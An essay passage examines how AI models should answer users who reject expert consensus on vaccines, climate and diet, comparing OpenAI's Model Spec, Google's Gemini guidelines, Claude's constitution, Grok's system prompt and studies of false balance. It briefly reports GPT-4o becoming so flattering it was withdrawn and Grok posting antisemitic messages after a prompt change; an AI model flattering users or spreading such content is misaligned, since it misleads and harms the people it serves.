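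Judges often keep relevant evidence from juries because jurors would probably give it too much weight. Goldman used this example in 1991 to argue that withholding evidence is sometimes justified. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Epistemic Paternalism*, goes further and defends a general policy of such interference, arguing that we can't rely on ourselves to improve our own thinking. Requiring consent would hinder this policy, since an overconfident person doesn't think she needs help and so won't ask for it.

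T. M. Scanlon, whom Ahlstrom-Vij argues against, based a defence of free expression on the idea that autonomous people must see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe. On this view, the parent has a complaint if the assistant manages the evidence she sees, even if she ends up with truer beliefs. Another objection is that if the same evidence can rationally support more than one belief, pushing someone from one reasonable belief to another may not do her any good. This objection has some force on questions such as how much a low-risk adult gains by eating less butter, but very little on whether the MMR vaccine causes autism.

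Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to tell the parent about the 2012 review that found the evidence on the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine inadequate. She might well take "inadequate evidence" to mean "possibly yes", so a consistent epistemic paternalist would consider leaving the review out. But the revised CDC page cites it, so she could find it within minutes and conclude that the assistant had hidden it. Also, a judge who excludes evidence follows published rules, and lawyers for both sides can object, whereas the parent can't object to an omission she doesn't know about. The assistant should mention the review and explain what "inadequate evidence" means.

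The assistant can still correct her. She asked a question, and an honest answer adds to her evidence, which she is free to dispute or ignore. The assistant interferes more with her inquiry if it conceals the experts' answer to avoid upsetting her, because it then decides for her which facts she considers. So a consistent opponent of epistemic paternalism should object to an assistant that flatters users.

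The paediatricians' opening line is harder to defend on these terms. "Sara gets 2 shots today" gives the parent no evidence, and it works partly because people tend to go along with a default. O'Leary and colleagues accept that defaults need justifying, and they think this one is justified because routine vaccines have a high benefit and a low risk. An assistant has less excuse for using the technique on someone who has asked it a question, because it can tell them what it recommends and why.

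### Answers inside a framework

An assistant can sometimes work within a user's view without misleading anyone. If a user asks what the Tower card means in tarot, the assistant can answer that it stands for sudden upheaval. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, uses tarot to make this point. The answer is honest because the context makes clear that the assistant is describing the practice, and the user can still ask whether tarot predicts anything.

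An assistant can answer many requests from people who reject expert consensus in the same way, by describing what other people do or think. The man with high cholesterol can ask what advocates of an all-meat diet eat for breakfast, and the climate user can ask how people who deny human-caused warming explain the recent heat. Adding a correction to every sentence of these answers would only make them harder to read.

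Anthropic advises more caution about alternative medicine, where the main danger is harm rather than dishonesty. If a parent asks which remedy a homeopath would give a feverish baby, the assistant can answer truthfully, just as it can explain what a tarot card means. But the parent may then give the baby the remedy instead of calling a doctor. The assistant should add that the remedy won't treat an infection and that a fever in a young baby needs medical attention.

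Answering from within the user's view can also be dishonest, because it depends on both sides understanding that the answer assumes that view. People who reject expert consensus usually think of their view as fact rather than as a framework. If the parent, who is certain that vaccines cause autism, asks which vaccine is most likely to cause it and the assistant names one, she will reasonably take the answer as confirmation that at least one of them does.

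A question about what to do also takes the conversation outside the framework. An assistant that explains what a tarot card means for the user's career is describing tarot, but if the user asks whether to resign on Monday and it answers from the cards alone, it is relying on tarot. Similarly, the assistant can explain why some parents reject the MMR vaccine, but it can't adopt their reasons as its own when a parent asks whether her child should get the vaccine.

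### Respecting a choice without endorsing the belief behind it

A user might want an assistant to respect his choice or to endorse his belief, and people often confuse the two. Respecting his choice means leaving the decision to him, not nagging, and helping him carry it out. Endorsing his belief means telling him that it's true or writing as if it were.

Doctors routinely recognise people's authority to decide without agreeing with them, and sometimes without continuing to treat them. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion because she believes God forbids it. Her surgeon can respect the refusal and plan the operation around it without sharing her belief. The doctor in the AAP's sample conversation tells the parent that "you are the one who decides", and a few lines later explains that the MMR vaccine isn't linked to autism. Michael Hopper, a paediatrician whom Montgomery also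 interviewed, tells parents that the decision is theirs, but his practice dismisses families who don't follow its vaccine policy.

A defender of the user-first view might reply that a belief can be part of who somebody is, so contradicting it is a kind of disrespect. It can feel that way, and a sneering correction is disrespectful. But the man has authority over his diet because it's his body and his life, and that gives him no special authority over what saturated fat does to his LDL, which doesn't depend on what he believes. Treating him as a capable adult includes assuming he can hear a disagreement and make up his own mind.

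Respect for choice therefore doesn't support the assistant adopting the user's facts. Much of the rest of the position still holds. The man decides how much risk to take for the sake of eating butter. His worries should shape what the assistant explains, as a patient's concerns shape what a doctor must disclose. His reports about his own body count as evidence. Once he has the relevant facts and has decided, the assistant should give him a good meal plan without secretly reducing the butter.

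The plan can include everything he asked for, but the assistant can't describe it as good for his cholesterol, because that would be false. If he asks for a plan that is full of butter and will lower his LDL, the assistant has to tell him that these aims conflict and ask which he cares about more.

The assistant should warn him once for each decision. If he comes back a month later for more recipes, it doesn't need to repeat the paragraph on LDL. But if he mentions that he has started having chest pains, the earlier warning no longer covers his situation, and the assistant should tell him to get medical help before offering more recipes.

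## The case for presenting both sides, and how much weight each should get

A user who has already decided that people aren't warming the climate asks why recent years have been so hot. The assistant could give her the experts' answer or one that assumes she is right. Some people would prefer that it describe both views and let her judge.

It can do that by giving the views equal space, or by saying how much evidence and expert support each one has. Sample answers show the difference. An assistant that gave only the consensus might write:

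> Recent years have been so hot mainly because people have added carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases to the air, mostly by burning coal, oil and gas. El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, made 2023 and 2024 hotter still.

With equal space for each view, the answer might be:

> People disagree about this. Many scientists say greenhouse gases from burning coal, oil and gas are trapping heat. Others say the climate has always changed, and that the sun and natural ocean cycles explain the recent heat. Both sides cite evidence, so it's worth reading both and making up your own mind.

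A weight-of-evidence answer might be:

> Nearly all climate scientists think the main cause of recent warming is the carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases that people have added to the air, mostly by burning coal, oil and gas. A few researchers, and many people outside the field, think the causes are mostly natural. The evidence strongly favours the human explanation, though the second group is right that nature matters from year to year. El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, made 2023 and 2024 hotter, but it comes and goes, so it can't explain a rise that has lasted for decades. The sun can't either, because satellites have measured it since the late 1970s and found no upward trend. The upper atmosphere has also cooled while the surface warmed. Greenhouse gases have that effect, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both.

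You could defend every sentence of the equal-space answer, but a reader who knew nothing else would wrongly conclude that climate scientists are divided. The weight-of-evidence answer includes everything in the consensus answer, along with what the user's view gets right and which observations count against the rest of it.

### Why show more than one view

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that people who know only their own side of a question know little even about that side, because they can't say what is wrong with the other. This applies as much to the user who blames the sun for warming as to people who accept the consensus. She may never have seen a good explanation of why scientists rule out the sun as the cause, and an answer that only states the consensus doesn't give her one.

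Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) brought a related idea to AI in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They worry that developers train models towards the preferences of an average person, although people differ in their values and perspectives. They describe three kinds of pluralism developers could aim for instead. An "Overton" pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas a society currently finds acceptable.) A steerable model takes on a particular perspective when asked. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as a given population would.

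Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but it would be a bad way to answer the parent. If a developer matched a model's answers to those of the US adults in the Annenberg survey, the model would tell about one parent in eight that vaccines cause autism.

Overton pluralism supports presenting both sides. It makes most sense for questions about values, such as how much risk of heart disease is worth accepting to eat butter. Reasonable people can answer these differently without anyone being mistaken, and an assistant that gave millions of users the same answer would unfairly influence their views. The argument is weaker for disputed factual claims, such as whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, because the two sides can't both be right.

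Still, some factual questions have a range of reasonable answers. To answer the man with high cholesterol accurately, an assistant would state firmly that saturated fat raises LDL, express less confidence about how much he would gain over five years from cutting it, and acknowledge that official bodies set different limits.

### What equal space does to readers

Journalists have much more experience with this problem than AI developers do. Reporters often quote one person from each side, which seems fair and spares them from judging who is right. When the evidence strongly favours one side, critics call the result false balance.

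In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined a sample of 636 articles on global warming published from 1988 to 2002 in the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes explain it. Another 35% mentioned both but emphasised the human role.

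Those figures are old, and newspapers have changed. *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) studied coverage from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers across five English-speaking countries, and rated about 90% of the articles as accurate on human-caused warming.

Experiments can show how balanced coverage affects readers, which counting articles can't. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One gave claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one only claims against it, one only claims for it, and one was about something else. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, apparently because they were more likely to think that experts were divided.

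A newspaper could try to fix this by printing the number of experts on each side. Koehler (2016) tested that in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* All participants saw a complete count of the experts on a panel who favoured each side of an issue. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. These comments shouldn't have changed anyone's view of how much the experts agreed, since the count already showed that.

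But people who read the comments perceived less expert agreement overall, and their ratings differed less between the high-consensus issues and the others. They were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy.

*When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2022) reports three experiments on how people respond to reading about climate change when the scientific view and its denial are given equal footing. This false balance lowered people's estimates of how much scientists agree. A weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers where expert opinion lies, reduced this effect.

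It's unclear why this statement helped when Koehler's count didn't fully protect his readers. Perhaps it helped because it states the conclusion, whereas readers have to interpret a count and remember it while reading two confident experts.

These experiments give developers good reason not to give both sides equal space on questions like whether vaccines cause autism. But the participants read short texts, couldn't ask questions about them, and weren't selected for already rejecting the consensus. People who do reject it might change their views less, or might see a balanced answer as their first fair hearing.

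### How OpenAI's rules have changed

OpenAI has written unusually detailed rules on this in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI has revised the document several times.

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) included the rule "Don't try to change anyone's mind", under which the assistant should inform users without trying to influence them. In the example, a user assumes that the Earth is flat. The approved reply is that some people believe this, but the scientific consensus is that the Earth is roughly a sphere. When the user insists, the assistant answers that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade the user.

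That reply does little harm to a man who thinks the Earth is flat. Giving the parent the same reply would end the discussion before she had heard any reasons, and her child would bear the risk.

The first draft, though, instructed the assistant to explain how much support each view has and to avoid overemphasising views with little backing, rather than to give every view equal space.

OpenAI had dropped the rule by February 2025. That month's version of its *Model Spec* (2025) puts much of its guidance on facts and opinions under the heading "Seek the truth together". On factual questions, it tells the assistant to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where several views matter, the assistant should give the best arguments for each and divide its attention according to how widely accepted and well supported they are. Where there is no valid opposing view, it should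 answer plainly, without "false neutrality".

One example in that version is nearly the reverse of the flat-Earth example. A user writes that taxes are bad and challenges the assistant to change his mind. OpenAI marks a reply as a violation if it says that he is entitled to his opinion and that the assistant isn't there to convince him. The examples differ because this user asked for an argument, and OpenAI allows most persuasion on request.

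The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) restricts unsolicited persuasion in a sentence that the February version lacks. The assistant may explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, but may not condemn it wholesale or "try to persuade the user". Yet the same version calls for an assistant that will respectfully disagree with users and challenge their thinking.

These instructions are compatible if the assistant can give reasons without pressing them. With the parent, that would mean explaining what the studies found, answering her questions and then leaving the decision to her. Paediatricians go further by returning to the subject and using motivational interviewing on parents who never asked for it.

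Both 2025 versions also say that the factual parts of an answer shouldn't change with how a user phrases the question. The climate user should therefore get the same facts as someone who asks neutrally, even if the assistant says more about natural causes because she brought them up.

Users and developers can override the assistant's default objectivity with explicit instructions. OpenAI gives the example of a developer telling the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and admits that the user may not know about the instruction. That example concerns a policy, and it's less clear how far a developer could go with a disputed claim. A company that sells "natural immunity" products might want an assistant that is sceptical of vaccines, and its customers could mistake that scepticism for the model's ordinary answer. OpenAI's usage policies restrict some kinds of deception.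 For ChatGPT itself, under the October version, the assistant must not let third-party customisation introduce biases that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

OpenAI updated its Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October it reorganised the document around five values and removed most of the detailed advice on style, but kept objectivity as the default (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. So the climate user can ask for the sceptics' best case, but the assistant shouldn't treat her obvious hope that the warming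 is natural as a request for it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have answers that are right for several reasons, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. The flat-Earth example has a similar weakness. No government agency suggests that the Earth might be flat, so the example doesn't show what the assistant should do when the CDC disagrees with nearly all vaccine researchers.

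Google's guidance for Gemini is shorter. *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* says that Gemini should avoid harmful inaccuracies, including medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus. *Our approach to the Gemini app* gives the example of a user who asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake. Gemini should explain that the landing was real and give the facts, then add that some people believe it was faked and set out their popular arguments. This is a weight-of-evidence answer. Google's medical rule refers directly to consensus, while OpenAI asks the assistant to consider evidence, acceptance and the reliability of sources.

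### Whether the models follow the rules

Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against those rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests OpenAI has since built to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

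Overall scores are only a rough guide to how a model treats users who reject expert consensus. A model could follow most of the Model Spec and still give vague answers when a parent gets angry about vaccines.

### What "in proportion" means

OpenAI's rule that views should get attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidence is hard to apply literally. Suppose the assistant has 200 words to answer the parent. If it divided them by what US adults believe, the view that childhood vaccines cause autism would get 26 words, because 13% hold it. If it divided them by what researchers believe, and one in a hundred agreed with the parent, her view would get two.

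Neither would help her much. She is asking because she believes the claim, so a useful answer has to spend most of its length discussing that claim. It might explain why signs of autism often appear around the time of the MMR vaccine, and how cohort studies tested whether the vaccine causes autism. The answer avoids false balance by making clear that the evidence is against the claim. The weight-of-evidence answer to the climate user is similar, since most of it concerns natural causes.

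An encyclopedia has more reason than an assistant to give each view space in strict proportion to the evidence, because each article is for all readers. An assistant answers one person, and can give her view as much space as it takes to explain what is wrong with it. The weight of the evidence should show mainly in what the answer concludes and how confidently.

Koehler's results suggest a limit to this. His readers could see the count of experts on each side, but reading an advocate for each side still gave them a less clear sense of how the experts were divided. An assistant that follows OpenAI's instruction to give the strongest arguments for each position could have the same effect, even if it first says that nearly all researchers agree. It would be safer to follow each argument with what researchers found when they tested it. The climate user would then read that El Niño raises temperatures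 and, in the next sentence, why it can't explain decades of warming.

### Who decides which views are reasonable

Critics reply that someone has to decide which views belong in the answer and how strong each one is, and they don't see why that should be a technology company.

Even when each side gets equal space, someone still has to choose the sides. The equal-space answer about the heat mentioned greenhouse gases and natural cycles. It left out the views that badly placed thermometers created the warming and that governments control the weather. Whoever wrote it had decided that those views didn't deserve a place, but the reader can't see that decision or the reasons for it.

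Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. The claim that vaccines cause autism fails the first criterion but might well pass the second, given how many US adults believe it. Popularity is a sensible test for values, because people with different values all deserve to be heard. But an assistant that applied this test to facts could include a false claim in its answer just because many people believe it.

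Assistants should weigh disputed claims by evidence and expert support. OpenAI gives extra weight to views that "reliable sources" support, which leaves the assistant to decide which sources are reliable. Until November 2025, most people would have considered the CDC's page on autism among the most reliable. An assistant that still does might present the question as open, while one that ignores the page would hide something the parent can easily find. The assistant should tell her what the CDC now says, that it is one agency's position, and that the WHO committee reached the opposite conclusion.

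The critics are right that this gives a company a lot of influence. If OpenAI misjudges which views have support, ChatGPT could repeat the mistake to millions of people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that widely used AI systems need a clear public framework for their behaviour. Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders criticise them, but the rules are too general to show how the model judged a particular claim.

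When an assistant weighs views by their evidence, it should state in its answer who holds each view and what the evidence is. A user asking about climate change can then look up the satellite measurements of the sun and object if the assistant has misreported them. She can't do this if the assistant tells her only that both sides cite evidence.

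## The case for the assistant's own reading of the evidence, even against official bodies

To tell a user how strong the evidence is for each view, an assistant needs a way to judge it. Usually it can rely on the judgement of an agency or professional body, but not when those bodies contradict each other, or when one reverses its position and the researchers don't. Under the fourth position, the assistant should then say what the evidence supports, no matter who disagrees.

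Letting an assistant rely on its own reading of the evidence can mean letting it contradict an official body when most researchers in the field do or, more ambitiously, letting it contradict the researchers too. Most of the recent disputes in the United States call only for the more modest version.

### What Anthropic and xAI tell their models

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude's confidence to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when that is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Anthropic calls it "epistemic cowardice" to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone. It also wants Claude to disagree with experts when Claude has good reason to, but the constitution doesn't define what counts as a good reason.

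But Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to help people reason for themselves, because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect a whole society. Anthropic accepts people relying on sources they can't check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as they would stop if the source became unreliable.

On political topics, Claude should by default offer balanced information and try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Politicians disagree about whether vaccines cause autism, but researchers have an empirical consensus that they don't, so this default doesn't require Claude to give the parent a two-sided answer.

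Anthropic gives Claude much less freedom to act on an unusual conclusion than to state one. In Claude's constitution, it calls for a "strong prior towards conventional, expected behavior", because Claude often lacks context, can't always check what it is told, and may reach a bad conclusion through plausible-looking steps. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) dates the constitution to 21 January 2026, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have replaced it since.

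xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach with its assistant Grok. In May 2025 it began publishing Grok's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The prompt described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". A version from that July told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages.

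E&E News reported in 2025 that Grok, asked whether climate change was an urgent threat, called it serious but said that its urgency depended on perspective and that there was extreme rhetoric on both sides. Newer versions may answer differently, but this answer shows how scepticism can differ from calibration. A calibrated assistant doubts a claim as much as the evidence warrants, which may be less than an agency doubts it. An assistant required to be sceptical of mainstream sources will tend to doubt them even when they are right.

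xAI's instruction is also hard to apply to vaccines. The CDC is about as mainstream as an authority can be, and it now disputes the consensus. Grok could obey by distrusting the CDC's new page or by distrusting the researchers who object to it.

### What "not ruled out" means

When the CDC rewrote its page on autism in November 2025, it cited the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. The CDC argued that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" didn't meet this standard because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines contribute to autism. It added that federal health agencies had made the statement in the past to prevent vaccine hesitancy.

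Demasi's *CDC Quietly Rewrites Its Vaccine–Autism Guidance* gives a sympathetic account of the change. She points out that official reviews in 1991, 2012 and 2021 all found the evidence on early-life vaccines inadequate. She also stresses that the MMR studies looked back at existing data and might miss a small group of vulnerable children.

Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, told CNN that no scientific study can show that one thing does not cause another. Studies can only limit how big an effect could be. For example, Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children in a study published in 2019. Those who had the MMR vaccine received autism diagnoses at 0.93 times the rate of those who hadn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. The difference could easily be chance, but the data are hard to reconcile with a vaccine that raises the average risk by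 more than about 2%. The researchers also found no increase among children with autistic siblings, although nobody can check every possible subgroup.

No study can show that an effect is exactly zero. If "ruled out" required that, the CDC couldn't say that bicycle helmets don't cause autism either.

The CDC also claims that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. But the WHO committee that met later that month reviewed 31 studies, including 11 that reported a possible association, and judged that those 11 had serious flaws in their methods.

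An assistant that read all this for itself might find fault with the old page as well. Good Morning America quotes its statement that "No links have been found between any vaccine ingredients and ASD" (autism spectrum disorder). That was a fair summary of the research, but a parent could take it to mean that researchers had studied every ingredient as thoroughly as the MMR vaccine. A calibrated answer to the parent would be more confident than the new page and a little more specific than the old one:

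The MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism. Large studies found no higher rate of autism in children who had it than in children who didn't. Researchers have studied some other infant vaccines less, but the good studies don't point to a link. The CDC now says on its website that studies haven't ruled out a link. No study can rule out a very small effect, so that is a poor reason to suspect one. A World Health Organization committee reviewed the research just after the CDC changed its page and found no link.

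The CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism again in July 2026. Bill Cassidy, a doctor and the Republican chair of the Senate health committee, then backed the nominee for CDC director. But *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency still calls the old claim not evidence-based. The asterisked heading that denies a link had stayed on the page because of an agreement with the committee's chair.

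Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, promised research that would find the causes of autism. By August 2026 he had missed his deadline and produced no evidence that vaccines are a cause, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls*.

### How much an agency's change of position tells us

Some people would say the CDC's reversal is itself evidence. The agency employs many experts, and an assistant shouldn't simply ignore it.

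As with the guru's followers, the agency's statement is weaker evidence if the agency would have made it anyway. Kennedy has questioned vaccine safety for more than twenty years, so an agency in his department might well have changed the page whether or not vaccines cause autism. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the chance of a rewrite under him was 80% if there is a link and 70% if there isn't. The rewrite then multiplies the odds of a link by 8/7. Someone who had put the odds at 1 to 1,000 should raise them to about 1.14 to 1,000.

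The same reasoning applies to the American Academy of Pediatrics, which had recommended much the same vaccines for years and would probably have kept doing so unless the evidence changed a lot. Its decision to stand by its schedule therefore adds little evidence beyond the studies behind that schedule. The assistant should spend most of its effort on those studies and on checking how well each body's reasons fit them.

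### Two vaccine schedules

The dispute over the schedule began in June 2025, when Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the CDC on who should get which vaccines. He cited their financial ties to drug companies, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* in The Defender, which belongs to Children's Health Defense, a group that campaigns against many vaccine policies. Siri defends the dismissals in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, arguing that the old members cared about promoting vaccines and hardly at all about their safety.

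In January 2026 the CDC cut the vaccines it recommends for every child to those against 11 diseases. The earlier list had 16 to 18, depending on the count. The administration argued mainly that American children got more vaccines than children in comparable countries, making the US a "global outlier", as The Blaze's *Trump spares kids from being Big Pharma's pin cushions* (2026) puts it. The CDC still recommended other vaccines for high-risk groups, or after a discussion between parent and doctor.

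The academy kept routine protection against more diseases. Its president, Andrew Racine, said paediatricians choose the age for each vaccine based on when a child's immune system will respond best and when the child is most vulnerable, according to IBTimes UK's *Doctors, Lawmakers Blast Trump's Childhood Vaccine Overhaul as 'Dangerous' and 'Deeply Concerning'*.

The academy and other medical groups had already sued over changes to COVID-19 vaccine advice, and they added the new schedule to their case. When Judge Brian Murphy blocked the January cut on 16 March, he also suspended the appointments of 13 of Kennedy's 15 committee members and all the votes the new committee had taken, according to Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026). Your Local Epidemiologist, in *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*,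 supports the plaintiffs and sets out the judge's three grounds:

- The CDC had bypassed the committee, although several federal laws tie insurance coverage and other benefits to its recommendations.
- The new committee wasn't fairly balanced, and only about six of its 15 members had meaningful expertise in vaccines.
- The government had given no real explanation for abandoning its usual process, other than that it was following a presidential memo.

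On 10 August President Trump signed an executive order that again recommended vaccines against the same 11 diseases for all children. It also advised splitting the MMR vaccine into three shots, Cancryn and Owermohle report in *Trump signs executive order aimed at reducing number of recommended childhood vaccines*. Trump said that doctors were pumping "vats" of vaccine into children. The order also presses states to weaken their own vaccine requirements, according to Mosbergen's *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (2026). In NEPM's *Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids* (2026), Racine expected parents to ask whether the science had changed and said it hadn't.

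In mid-November 2026 the January cut was still blocked. The government has appealed only the suspension of the committee's members. At a hearing on 6 October, one appeal judge said he couldn't tell what authority that part of Murphy's order rested on (Muyskens, 2026, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). So the government might win back its committee but not its schedule. *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, by Jaxen in a newsletter critical of vaccines, reports that the CDC has asked for nominations for new members and that the committee's next meeting is due in February 2027. The Defender's *HHS Misses Deadline for Task Force Report on Safer Childhood Vaccines* reports that a federal task force also missed the order's 8 November deadline for proposals on making childhood vaccines safer.

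Murphy ruled on how the government made its decision, so neither his ruling nor a partial reversal on appeal would show whether 11 is the right number. An assistant that read only the headline about the ruling might tell the parent that a court had found the shorter schedule unsafe.

A vaccine schedule is a recommendation, so two competent bodies can agree on the facts and still set different schedules. Hepatitis B is more common in some countries than in others, and health services differ in how reliably they find the babies most at risk, so a government might reasonably offer that vaccine to every newborn or only to some. The assistant can be firm about what each vaccine prevents and how safe it is, and then explain why countries' schedules differ.

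An assistant can also check whether a body applies its own reasons consistently, which takes no training in immunology. Comparison with other countries might support a shorter vaccine list, but it doesn't support splitting the MMR vaccine, because no peer country does that, as CBS News points out. Separate shots aren't available in the US, so a parent who decided to wait for them would leave her child unprotected against measles, perhaps for years.

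Sometimes there is no official position to follow. In August, the Food and Drug Administration approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. The suspended committee can't recommend it or advise against it, and one patient's insurer wouldn't pay for it even though his doctor had advised him to get it, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*. An assistant that only repeated official recommendations would have none to give him, but one that reads the evidence could describe the trial results and explain that the recommendation is missing because the committee is suspended, which isn't evidence for or against the vaccine.

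### Butter and greenhouse gases

The 2025–2030 dietary guidelines, published in January 2026, pose a similar problem for the man with high cholesterol. An expert advisory committee had recommended more beans, peas and lentils and less red and processed meat. The administration set aside much of that advice and gave more prominence to meat and full-fat dairy. It argued that more high-quality research is needed on which fats best support long-term health.

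The man could cite the guidelines' approval of butter to support his meal plan. The same guidelines limit saturated fat to 10% of calories, which is about 22 grams a day on a 2,000-calorie diet. A tablespoon of butter contains about 7 grams, so three tablespoons use up nearly the whole allowance before he has eaten any beef or cheese. Two tablespoons would reach the American Heart Association's limit of 6%. An assistant can use this arithmetic to tell him that his plan exceeds the limit in the document he is citing, without needing its own theory of heart disease.

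The climate user might say that even the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has given up on global warming. In 2009 the agency found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and this "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars. In July 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal it. The proposal drew on a Department of Energy report by five researchers, who argued that warming does less damage than people commonly believe.

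That September, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence and concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger. The EPA repealed the finding anyway in February 2026, and opponents took it to court. In the final version, the agency relied mainly on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act doesn't let it regulate car emissions to address global climate change. That argument doesn't contradict the National Academies' report. The assistant should tell the user that the repeal changed policy but isn't evidence that the warming is natural.

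### The federal order on "truth-seeking" AI

Governments can also try to influence how assistants read the evidence. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

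To carry out the order, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies in December 2025 that they must write both principles into their contracts and obtain documents from the developer, such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of how the model works and its limits. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles. The order covers what agencies buy, so it doesn't directly govern what ChatGPT or Claude tells a parent at home, but it could still affect those answers if a developer doesn't want to train a separate model for the government.

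The order doesn't mention vaccines or define official positions as true. Read literally, it would support the calibrated answer above, which gives priority to scientific inquiry and acknowledges gaps in the evidence. But much depends on who decides which information is "reliable". An official in Kennedy's department might count the CDC's page as reliable, conclude that the information is contradictory, and decide that a flat statement about the MMR vaccine breaks the rule. A vaccine researcher could argue that a hedged statement breaks it, because hedging misrepresents the science.

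Anthropic's rule has the same weakness, since someone at Anthropic has to decide whether Claude's confidence was justified. But a federal agency would enforce the order while the same government takes a side in the dispute. A developer that wanted to keep its contracts might find it easier to add some doubt to every answer about vaccines, including those its other customers see. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this.

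### Whether an assistant can have its own reading

Since nearly everything an assistant knows about vaccines is other people's testimony, critics can fairly ask what its "own reading" amounts to.

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) describes a mistake that clever people often make, which is to pass judgement on questions outside the field they are competent in, where they lack the evidence, the skills to interpret it, or both. Linus Pauling, for example, won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease, against the judgement of medical researchers. Success in one field can make the mistake harder to notice, because trespassers feel competent and may lack the skills they would need to see that they aren't.

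Ballantyne thinks people may sometimes cross into other fields. Many questions belong to several fields. Whether vaccines cause autism, for example, involves at least epidemiology, immunology and child psychiatry, so an epidemiologist who answers it alone is trespassing a little too. He suggests that people work with experts from the other fields, and that trespassers should often be much less confident than they are.

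Unlike Pauling, an assistant has learned from the literature of all three fields, and it can retrieve a study that a specialist has forgotten. But it is more likely to lack the practical knowledge that researchers seldom write down, such as which clinics diagnose autism late or which registry has unreliable dates, and it may miss unpublished results. Its ability to write fluently about a study also doesn't show that it understood the study, just as Pauling's prize didn't show that he understood cancer.

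An assistant should overrule a field's consensus only when its own answer is more likely to be right. Suppose the consensus is right on 95% of questions of some kind, and the assistant's own reading is right on 80%, with mistakes unrelated to the field's. They disagree when the field is right and the assistant is wrong, which happens 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of the time, or when the field is wrong and the assistant is right, which happens 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of the time. So when they disagree, the field is right in 19 cases out of 23, or about 83%. The assistant would have to be right more than 95% of the time for its answer to be the more likely one.

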